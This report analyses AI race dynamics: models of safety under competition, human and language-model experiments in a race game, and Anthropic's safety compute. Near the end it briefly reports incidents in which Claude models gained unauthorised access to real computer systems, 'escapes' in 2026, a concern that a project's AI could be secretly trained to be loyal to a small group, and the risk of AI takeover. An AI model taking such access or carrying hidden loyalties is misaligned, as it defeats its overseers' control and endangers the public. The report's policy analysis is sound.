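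Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer quadruples its compute for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles. If θ is 2, the extra safety compute doubles its safety, but the doubled performance divides safety by four, so safety ends up at half its previous level. If the odds of avoiding a disaster were four to one, they fall to two to one, which lowers the chance of avoiding one from 80 to 67 percent. If θ is 0.5, the same increase in compute raises that chance from 80 to about 85 percent.

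Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition applies when identical developers compete. Cheaper compute makes them less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer otherwise. More resources therefore increase safety only if safety work keeps up with the growing difficulty of the task. They cite some evidence that results on certain safety tests improve with compute as their formula assumes, but acknowledge that researchers have studied this far less than they have studied performance.

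The result that most favours a single project comes from making compute cheaper for only one developer. As the price that developer pays approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent. The developer gets so far ahead that others cannot realistically compete, and it can use its cheap compute for safety instead of performance.

The favoured developer in this result has almost free compute and rivals that cannot catch up, and a merger might not provide both. According to a footnote in the paper, the result also depends on a prize of fixed size. It is not strictly true if developers value building advanced AI sooner even when nobody is competing with them. A real project would value speed for many reasons, including revenue, medical advances and military power.

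Unless θ is low, making compute slightly cheaper for one developer at first reduces safety, and safety recovers only when the price falls much further. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper by one of its authors, explains that a developer slightly behind may give up safety to catch up. It concludes that an overwhelming advantage tends to be safest, while a small one can be especially dangerous. A merger that left a strong rival just behind could create this danger.

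Jensen and colleagues also ask which developer a government should support if it can afford only a limited subsidy. In their example, one developer is twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the subsidy halves the price of compute. When the conflict between safety and performance is moderately strong, supporting the more productive developer works best, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it. When the conflict is very strong, giving no subsidy is best. When it is weak, supporting the less productive developer can be better.

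Backing the more careful developer can also fail to improve safety. The support improves safety if the competitor thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the two developers differ only a little, it may lead the careless one to cut more corners than the careful one can make up for. Supporting the careless developer can then be better, because its careful rival will not respond as recklessly. This matters for plans to build a national project around whichever company seems most responsible.

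The paper's equations could not be solved exactly, so it uses a computer to find equilibria for many combinations of values and checks that each claim holds. There could be exceptions among the combinations it did not test. The model also assumes that all developers want to win, and that they care about safety only because they would lose the prize or suffer other losses in a disaster.

### Trailing developers and safer technology

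In the models described so far, a developer chooses once how careful to be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn over time as they race to be first to use a new military technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance a level in each period. It can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A more capable version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. At the highest level of knowledge the technology is completely safe, so a state that waits may eventually be able to win without risking a disaster.

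The paper finds that making the technology safer can increase the overall chance of disaster. A state that would have held back, or used the weaker version, may decide that the most capable version is now safe enough to use. Its rival then has more reason to hurry too. The paper calls this risk compensation.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is a level ahead of the other. The weaker, better understood version carries a 5 percent chance of disaster each time a state uses it. The table shows what happens as the most capable version becomes safer. The behaviour comes from the paper, and the final column gives the resulting chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's rules and values.

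| Risk each time a state uses its most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version only if they become level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits, but both use the most capable one if they become level | 9% |
| 15% | Both always use the most capable version | 16% |
| 6% | Both always use the most capable version | 6% |

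Reducing the risk of each use from 22 to 15 percent therefore quadruples the overall danger. Further reductions lower the danger, because by then the states are already using the most capable version, but even at 6 percent per use the race is more dangerous than it was at 22 percent. When several equilibria are possible, the paper uses the one with the lowest risk, so actual states might face more danger.

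An AI developer might behave similarly if a new safeguard persuaded it to release a model that it would otherwise have withheld, but did not make the release safe. This complicates the hope that research to reduce the alignment tax would make a single project unnecessary. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results about powerful weapons until those results reduce the danger substantially. They also find that safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states are already willing to use their most dangerous technology.

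The model also implies that a larger lead is not always safer. When enmity is high and the trailing state's technology has a reasonable chance of success, that state may gamble on using the technology before understanding the risks. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely and would have less reason to gamble. A close race can then be less dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is only moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to have much chance, that state waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up.

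Armstrong's model has no such frustrated laggard, because a team far behind cannot win without taking so much risk that it prefers to let the leader succeed. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state can win while it is behind, and falling further behind does not directly reduce its chance of making its own technology work. Whether AI development resembles the Stafford model depends on whether a trailing developer could gain a decisive advantage by deploying a weaker system first. That seems more plausible for cyberattacks or weapons than for a commercial chatbot.

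The paper extends its model to three states. For intermediate levels of enmity and of the weaker technology's performance, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than one with a single leader or a three-way tie. So if two American leaders merged and left one hostile Chinese competitor behind, the race would not necessarily become safer in this model. Greater enmity never reduces the danger in the model, and the paper suggests that building trust may be a better policy than widening or narrowing the gap between rivals.

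*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety research raises the level of capability that is safe, and a company that exceeds that level exposes both to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one possible equilibrium, both companies race at full speed forever. In another, they pace themselves, holding back progress so that safety research can catch up. In the pacing equilibrium, the company behind always races, while the leader advances a certain distance beyond the safe level and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. When the companies are level, both pause unless they have gone too far beyond what is safe.

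Competing companies can therefore slow down without merging or signing an agreement, but the same conditions may also lead them to race. The paper shows that when risk rises in proportion to the distance beyond the safe level, racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as quickly as the companies can advance.

The effect of secrecy also changes when companies can respond to each other over time. In Armstrong's model, teams that did not know they were close had less reason to cut corners, which reduced the danger. Gan cites a 2026 study by Fudenberg and Koh of two companies that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. In that study, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a company that pauses needs some way of knowing that its rival has not secretly gone ahead.

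## How much safety a developer with no rivals would choose

A single project could pause without wondering, as a company in a race must, whether a rival has secretly gone ahead. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team without rivals chooses total safety, but only because the model assumes that a team gives up nothing for safety except its position in the race. Real safety work also uses chips and staff that could be earning money.

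### When safety costs output

Consider a hypothetical developer with no rivals. It spends a fraction x of its resources on safety and the rest on products, so its output is 1 − x. The chance of a catastrophe is

d = 0.3 × exp(−10x)

This is 30 percent with no safety work, and each further tenth of its resources that the developer spends on safety cuts it by about 63 percent. A catastrophe destroys the developer's output and also harms other people. The developer chooses the x that maximises

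(1 − x)(1 − d) − L × d

where L is the harm to outsiders that the developer takes into account, measured in units of its maximum output.

If L is 0, the developer counts only its own losses. It spends about 11 percent of its resources on safety and leaves a catastrophe risk of about 10 percent. Spending another percentage point would lower the risk to about 9 percent, but the developer would lose slightly more in output than it gained in security. If L is 10, the same developer with the same technology spends about 35 percent and leaves a risk of about 0.9 percent.

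Suppose a catastrophe would harm outsiders by 10 and the developer ignores that harm. Its choice then exposes them to an expected loss of about 1, which is more than the 0.8 the developer expects to earn.

To see the effect of competition, we can add an identical rival. For every point of resources a developer spends on safety beyond what its rival spends, it also loses customers worth one point of output, or five points in a fiercer market. Each developer loses its own output only if it causes the catastrophe itself. The table shows what each developer spends on safety in equilibrium and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe.

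| Market | Developers count only their own losses | Developers also count an outside harm of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | Spends 11%, risk 10% | Spends 35%, risk 0.9% |
| Rival, one point lost | Each spends 5%, risk 32% | Each spends 28%, risk 4% |
| Rival, five points lost | Each spends nothing, risk 51% | Each spends 17%, risk 10% |

In the fiercer market, removing the rival lowers the risk from 51 to 10 percent. Making both developers count the harm to outsiders while they still compete lowers it by the same amount. In the milder market, counting the harm helps more than removing the rival. But if the outside harm were 1 instead of 10, removing the rival would help more in both markets.

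### Whose losses a developer counts

A real developer probably counts some of the harm from a global catastrophe, because its owners and staff would be among the victims. It may count very little of a narrower harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the company does not. A government that owned the project might care about harm to its own citizens but much less about harm abroad.

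Even models in which companies restrain themselves often ignore harm to outsiders. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two companies care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, though a high enough risk still rules out permanent racing. According to the paper, if companies also counted losses to society, they would find it easier to pace themselves and would race in fewer situations.

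Gan's model of three competing labs separates the effects of rivalry and shared danger. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The racing labs take 18 months to cross this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and calls them illustrative, so the contrast between racing and the common rule is more informative than any single figure.

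The three labs race partly to win the commercial prize for arriving first, and partly because each bears only a share of the danger its speed creates for them all. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk, but it closes less if Gan removes the effect of shared danger first. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap. When the racing risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap if removed first and 44 percent on average.

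Merging the labs would remove both causes. The merged lab would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger that its research created for the industry, so in this model it would choose the same 69-month pace as the common rule. This result strongly favours a single project, but it assumes that the lab is very patient. The labs' payoffs do not include the services that customers receive in the meantime, so a merged lab's only reason to hurry is a discount rate of 3 percent a year. The model also leaves out losses to people outside the labs.

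### Taking compute from customers

In Gan's model, a single lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator then moves more compute into safety, taking it from capability research, from customers or from both. The model represents a rival only as a limit on delay, so each level of capability can arrive at most 12 months late. The regulator also limits how much service customers lose, which in the main case is at most 11.5 percent of what they would have received over 18 months, or about two months of average service.

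Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage. A year of research at the starting 5 percent share cuts all later danger by almost two-thirds. If the regulator takes compute only from customers and keeps the shares constant, the safety share can rise to 14.8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

The regulator does better by concentrating safety work at the start, which lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a milder version. The lab begins with more than a third of its compute in safety, then returns to 5 percent about halfway along the model's scale of capability. What the lab learns early protects against nearly all the later danger. Customers also lose less early on, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models to serve them with.

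Capability research continues at full speed under this plan, so no milestone is delayed. Gan also tests plans that may slow it. In Gan's model, capability research ends once AI surpasses human scientists, which frees its chips for other work. If customers can use all of those chips, they lose a large improvement in service for each month of delay, so taking the safety compute from customers does less harm than slowing research. If customers can't use them all, they lose less from delay, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research too.

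In the main case, research should contribute if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all compute after the change. The table shows the lowest risk of catastrophe that Gan found with the most flexible plans, starting from 75 percent.

| Service customers lose | All extra safety compute comes from customers | Research may contribute, and customers can use the freed chips | Research may contribute, and customers cannot use the freed chips |
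|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Slowing research makes little difference when customers give up a small amount of service, but a large difference when they give up more. Research is also a better source of safety compute when it uses most of the lab's chips. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research is a better option in the model than taking more compute from customers. But the 73 percent also includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so research's share could be low enough to reverse the conclusion.

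The deadline that represents the rival never restricts the regulator in these plans. The model allows a milestone to be delayed by up to 12 months, and no plan delays one by more than 5.5. Safety is limited by how much service customers can lose, so removing the rival would leave every figure in the table unchanged. A lab only three months ahead would have to avoid some of the larger cuts to research, but it could still take compute from customers without delaying anything.

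However, a real lab that rationed its service would lose customers to competitors, and Gan does not model this. A single project's customers would have no alternative, so it could ration service for safety much more easily. In the model, the regulator also makes all the decisions, and the lab has no goals of its own. The model therefore shows what a lone project could achieve under instruction, but is little evidence of what the project would choose.

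The figures also depend on how well safety research works. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan took the 40 percent from the AI Futures Project, which gave it as a judgment about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The model also assumes that the regulator can tell safety research from capability research, and that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists. When Gan lets the danger continue after that point, one of the plans leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

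### What would still hurry a single project

Anthropic said in its filing that demand for its compute had historically exceeded supply. A developer in that position loses revenue whenever it moves chips from customers to safety, whether or not it has rivals. Gan infers that Anthropic already serves fewer customers than it could to keep chips in research, partly to stay ahead of competitors. A single project would not need to stay ahead, but it could use the freed chips to serve more customers instead of doing more safety research.

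The project's funders would have their own reasons to want speed. Private investors would want a return, and a government might want military or economic advantages. Forethought, a research organisation, warns that if a country merges its projects partly to build AGI before China, its leaders may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. The merger would have publicly committed them to using that lead for speed.

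A conscientious project would also have reasons to hurry. People outside the developer benefit from AI, for example through better medicine, and caution delays or reduces those benefits. Suppose that in the earlier example outsiders gain four times as much from the developer's output as the developer does, and that the developer counts those gains as well as the outside harm of 10. It then spends about 22 percent of its resources on safety and leaves a risk of about 3.5 percent. When it counted the harm but not outsiders' gains, it spent 35 percent and left a risk of 0.9 percent. The lower spending isn't careless, but people who care less about the benefits, or more about the harm, would want the project to spend more.

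### What a single project would lose

Outsiders can compare the safety practices of competing developers. When Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not need to slow down, they could compare that claim with OpenAI's pause. If only one project existed, they would find it much harder to judge whether a two-week pause was generous or whether its testing was thorough.

Forethought adds that a single project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. It is particularly concerned that someone could secretly train the project's AI to be loyal to a small group. Without experts at rival companies, there might be nobody outside the project able to detect this. A merger would also weaken the race to the top, in which companies compete to look responsible.

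A researcher who thinks an AI company is reckless can now join a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. In a single project, they could leave only by giving up frontier work. Threats to leave would also put less pressure on the project's leaders, because there would be no rival to hire the people who left. This matters most if the leaders take little interest in the risks and, as Redwood Research's post describes, act only when employees or other stakeholders push them.

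Public oversight could replace some of this pressure. A government could put inspectors inside the project or protect staff who report problems to an outside body. But the government would have to set up these safeguards deliberately, and the project would have a strong interest in weakening them.

### Arguments for and against concentration

Economists have another reason to expect few frontier developers. Training a leading model is very expensive, while serving each additional user is cheap, so the largest developer can spread its training costs over the most customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could.

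One argument is that an AI monopoly could be safer. Competitors may release products quickly and neglect safety research, while a responsible monopolist would give society time to understand the technology and regulate it. A small number of developers would also be easier to monitor. Monopolists usually charge more and sell less than competing companies. This is normally bad for the public, but if AI products harm people who do not use them, selling less may reduce the harm.

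Vipra and Korinek also describe how a monopoly could make AI more dangerous. High profits would give it more money to develop powerful models, and as the main buyer of chips and research talent, it could pay less for both. A company also has less reason to improve its product, including its privacy safeguards, when customers cannot easily switch. The monopoly would have much at stake in regulation and could lobby for weak rules. If much of the economy relied on a single model, one error or successful attack could affect many industries at once.

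Their argument that monopoly is safer depends on the monopolist being responsible. Some leading companies had publicly promised to put safety first, but Vipra and Korinek warned that the profit motive could undermine those promises. They recommend keeping the market open to new competitors and regulating leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, price and access. Such rules would make a monopoly take into account harms that it might otherwise ignore, so part of the safety that supporters of a single project expect from the merger would come from regulation.

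Forethought considers a merger of the Western projects, which would leave China as a competitor. It expects less racing between Western companies, but doubts the reduction would be large, because regulation could also restrain them without a merger. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the West's compute could speed up its research and extend its lead, giving it more time to be careful later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and the merged Western project might become bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also try to slow the Western project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

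Merging projects could improve or worsen security. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and probably more help from government security services. It would also be a more valuable target, and might provoke more serious attacks earlier. If China stole the model's weights, the project would lose much of the lead that was supposed to give it time to be careful.

Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good. Its main reason is that one organisation, closely tied to one government, would control the most capable AI, which would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control of a country. Forethought doubts that checks and balances would survive once the project had that much power. It also expects that merging would only slightly reduce the risk that AI itself takes over.

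Forethought holds this view with little confidence and lists ways it could be wrong. Regulation may fail to restrain competing companies, or only a merged project may be able to protect its models from theft. The judgment also depends on how likely a disaster from misaligned AI is. Forethought's researchers put the chance below 10 percent, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone with a much higher estimate could accept more concentration of power in exchange for a modest gain in safety. The analysis dates from 2024, before the escapes and pauses of 2026, which may have changed some people's estimates.

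Forethought thinks the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one design it suggests, a central project does only the pretraining and safety testing, then shares models slightly less advanced than its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. This would limit the project's power and preserve some competition for customers.

The central project might still spend too little on safety, even on ordinary faults that its customers care about. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The supplier's safety work reduces accidents for all of them, and the supplier earns a return on that work through the access fee it negotiates. Because the businesses keep part of the benefit, the supplier may invest less than would maximise the industry's total profit.

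If an improvement costs the supplier 60 and saves the businesses 100, but the supplier can raise its fees by only 50, it will not make the improvement, although the industry as a whole would gain 40. Tsoy's model covers faults such as offensive answers and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. The problem is probably worse for catastrophes, because many victims would not be customers and could not pay the supplier for their safety.

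## Experiments in which people and language models play the race

Race models assume that developers work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Experimenters can test this by putting people in a simplified race, paying them according to the result, and recording how often they give up safety for speed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) did this with volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) then gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

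### The rules of the game

Each volunteer represented a company racing a stranger's company for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. They also earned points, worth two pence each, based on both players' choices.

| Player's choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
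|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The average length was therefore nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly said ten. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied companies took 50 each.

A setback could happen only at the end of the race, when the winner, or both players in a tie, might lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The loser kept the points from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

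### Why Unsafe pays now and costs later

In any single round, Unsafe dominates Safe, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the rival does. It earns 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one, and it moves the company further. The risk affects only the final payout, not the points for that round.

The comparison changes over the whole race. The table shows a player's expected earnings, in points, over an average race if both players make the same choice in every round, calculated with the formulas from Fernández Domingos and Han.

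| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice against either kind of rival. At 60 percent, it is better to match the rival, so two players who trust each other could both stay Safe, but a player who expects the rival to choose Unsafe does better choosing Unsafe too. Even at 90 percent, Unsafe is slightly better against a rival who always chooses it.

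Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which makes mutual caution fragile. If a rival always chooses Safe, a player can win by half a step by choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this carries only a 10 percent risk and raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

In the game, losers cannot suffer a setback, so a player facing a reckless rival at 90 percent does best by staying half a step behind. A real company that came second would still suffer if the winner's AI caused a global catastrophe.

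### What people chose

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds volunteers for research. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. From the second round onwards, those 338 chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time. The share was 64 percent in the group with a 10 percent maximum risk and 56 percent in each of the other two groups.

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Each person's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, did not predict who would choose Unsafe. The group with a 10 percent maximum took more risks in a simple comparison. However, the researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in risk-taking was not statistically significant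 in the analyses that adjusted for nationality, age and sex.

The rival's last move better predicted what people did. In one analysis, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it too, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would make their players appear to copy each other. In a model that allowed for such differences between pairs, the comparable link was about half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance.

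The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of disadvantage raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result barely reached statistical significance and lost it when the researchers left the player's first move out of the analysis. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders more likely than players who were behind to choose it again. An analysis that assumed position had the same effect in every situation also found slightly more risk-taking among players who were ahead.

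In the game, unsafe moves are faster, so reckless players tend to end up in front, which could hide a real tendency for people to take risks when they fall behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of cause and effect.

Studies of other kinds of competition give some evidence that people react to their rank. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Rankings and tournament prizes each led underperforming professionals to take more risk, but only the prizes affected students. A volunteer's reaction to trailing by a step may therefore be a poor guide to how an executive would react when a competitor's model tops the rankings.

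Few of the volunteers seem to have calculated their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population that gradually copies whichever of four simple strategies earns most. When copying depends strongly on earnings, the simulation predicts Unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three levels of risk, according to a reconstruction by Pham and colleagues. The volunteers were much less sensitive to the risk. The simulation matched their choices best when earnings had almost no influence on which strategy players adopted. This is a reason to be careful with race models that assume every developer responds exactly to its incentives.

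### What language models chose

Pham and colleagues compared people with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five of them smaller, cheaper versions. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of risk. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds and, from a statistical analysis, which information best predicted its choices from the second round on.

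| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Level of risk or rival's last move |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No strong predictor |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Level of risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
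| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Level of risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it did not play like a person. People's habits varied far more than those of most models. The researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. These choices were closer to the theory's predictions than any that people made. Because both copies respond to the risk in this way, the rival's last move predicts the model's next one even if the model ignores its rival, so self-play reveals little about how the model reacts to a rival.

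The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect than the state of the race. The researchers told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, using a six-point scale from most cautious to boldest. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An AI agent making decisions for a company might therefore be about as reckless as it is instructed to be.

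It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and expected earnings only 17 percent. The seven models in the comparison did not take this test, so their choices may reflect a strategy or just a reaction to the words "safe" and "unsafe".

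### Adding more companies

The race model described by the Harris School of Public Policy predicts that each company spends a smaller fraction of its resources on safety as more companies enter. Pham and colleagues had two of the language models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, play races among three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew.

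This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the payoffs changed along with the number of companies. Under the multiplayer rules, a round where everyone chooses Safe gives each company 0.33 points in a race of three, 0 in a race of four, and −0.2 in a race of five. The prompts were also longer, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

When its instructions did not mention an attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time if its company was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent if it was last. With bold instructions, it chose Unsafe more often as a leader (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues think this is probably because companies that often choose Unsafe move into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

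Better evidence comes from people in a simpler contest. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) gave 192 Norwegian students 100 points in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any number of points in a lottery. A bet had an 80 percent chance of losing and a 20 percent chance of returning several times the stake. Only the student with the most points in each group won any money.

The best strategy was to bet nothing. With three rivals, a student who bet less than the others would win whenever all three rivals lost their bets, which would happen 51 percent of the time. The students still bet an average of 18 points when they had one rival and 37 when they had three. When the researchers also told them each round's winning score, the average rose to about 50. More competition made people take risks that did not help them win. The effect of hearing about the winner may be more relevant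 to AI companies, because they often see rivals announce new models.

*The effect of competition on risk taking in contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared contests between two and eight players and varied how much small differences in performance affected the outcome. People were especially likely to take more risks when there were more players and small differences counted for more. This is consistent with the concern in race models about close contests in which the highest score wins outright.

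### What the experiments leave out

Volunteers in the AI race played alone for a few minutes and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A developer has billions of dollars at stake, but also staff who can object, customers who can leave, and a reputation to protect. The volunteers could see their exact risk, which no AI developer can. They also could not talk to their rival or agree to slow down.

In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had it, so the results give no evidence about how much people care about harm to outsiders. Some volunteers might have been more careful if a setback had cost a stranger money.

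Richer simulations are less controlled. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018, participants explore how advanced AI might develop over many years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. They have watched many games, but without a controlled comparison they cannot isolate the effect of having a rival.

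None of these experiments tested a developer without rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han kept two competitors in every race and changed only the maximum risk. Pham and colleagues used between two and five companies, and the smallest groups in the betting and contest experiments had two players. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure, but they did not vary that pressure, so their experiment cannot show how much reducing it would help.

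If the multiplayer scoring in the AI race is extended to a single company, Safe earns 3 points a round, Unsafe earns 4, and the company is certain to win the 100-point prize. Over nine rounds, always choosing Safe would earn an expected 127 points. Always choosing Unsafe would earn an expected 122 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 54 at 60 percent and 14 at 90 percent. Safe is better in all three cases because there is no faster rival to take the prize.

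This result depends on the size of the prize that a setback would destroy. If the prize were 20 points instead of 100, always choosing Unsafe would earn more at the 10 percent maximum, even with no rival. People also might not choose what earns the most. Among Eriksen and Kvaløy's students with a single rival, 37 percent of bets were above zero, although the optimal bet was zero. Without a version of the experiment in which people play alone, we can't tell how much of that risk-taking came from having a rival.

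## How much compute and staff developers give to safety

The experiments with volunteers and language models did not test a developer without rivals. Developers' spending does not show what such a developer would do either, since they all have rivals, but it gives a baseline for judging how much a merger would have to change. The two most prominent figures for the share given to safety are 20 percent at OpenAI and 6 percent at Anthropic. They cannot be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's was a promise about four years of work and Anthropic's describes a single week.

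### One week at Anthropic

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety. The share was about 12 percent in research that AI systems carried out.

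Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), a Spanish-language report, lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) among the work Anthropic counted as safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. If this mixed work took another 10 percent of research compute, counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 11 percent.

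If the 6 percent total includes the research that AI carried out, that research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because half the compute at a 12 percent safety share would account for all 6 percent. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining compute was 4 percent. Large training runs may explain some of the difference. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a huge frontier model, so safety could take up more than 6 percent of its researchers' attention.

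Anthropic also uses chips to serve customers, so safety received a smaller fraction of the company's total compute. If half of all its compute went to research, safety received 3 percent of the total. Gan's model of a lab that divides its compute started higher, with 5 percent of the total in safety and 50 percent in capability research. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal reporter's finding that Anthropic spent more on compute in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. Three percent of that half-year's spending would be more than $8 million a week.

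Measuring the safety share of compute over a single week can be misleading, because training runs start and stop. Suppose a developer always uses 6 units of compute a week for safety, while its other research uses 94 units during a big training run and 44 afterward. Its safety share doubles from 6 to 12 percent when the run ends, although its safety work has not changed. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly. The same effect could raise its safety share during the six-week delay to pretraining, even if it did no extra safety work.

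The sample week also came before Anthropic had responded publicly to that summer's failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had reported these on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. Anthropic has since moved more staff to safety, so its safety share may now be higher.

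In the September post, Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. This fits the idea that competition lowers the share of compute that goes to safety. But the remark is weak evidence about safety compute in particular, because it covered all three of the post's measurements, including how much research AI does and how well staff oversee it.

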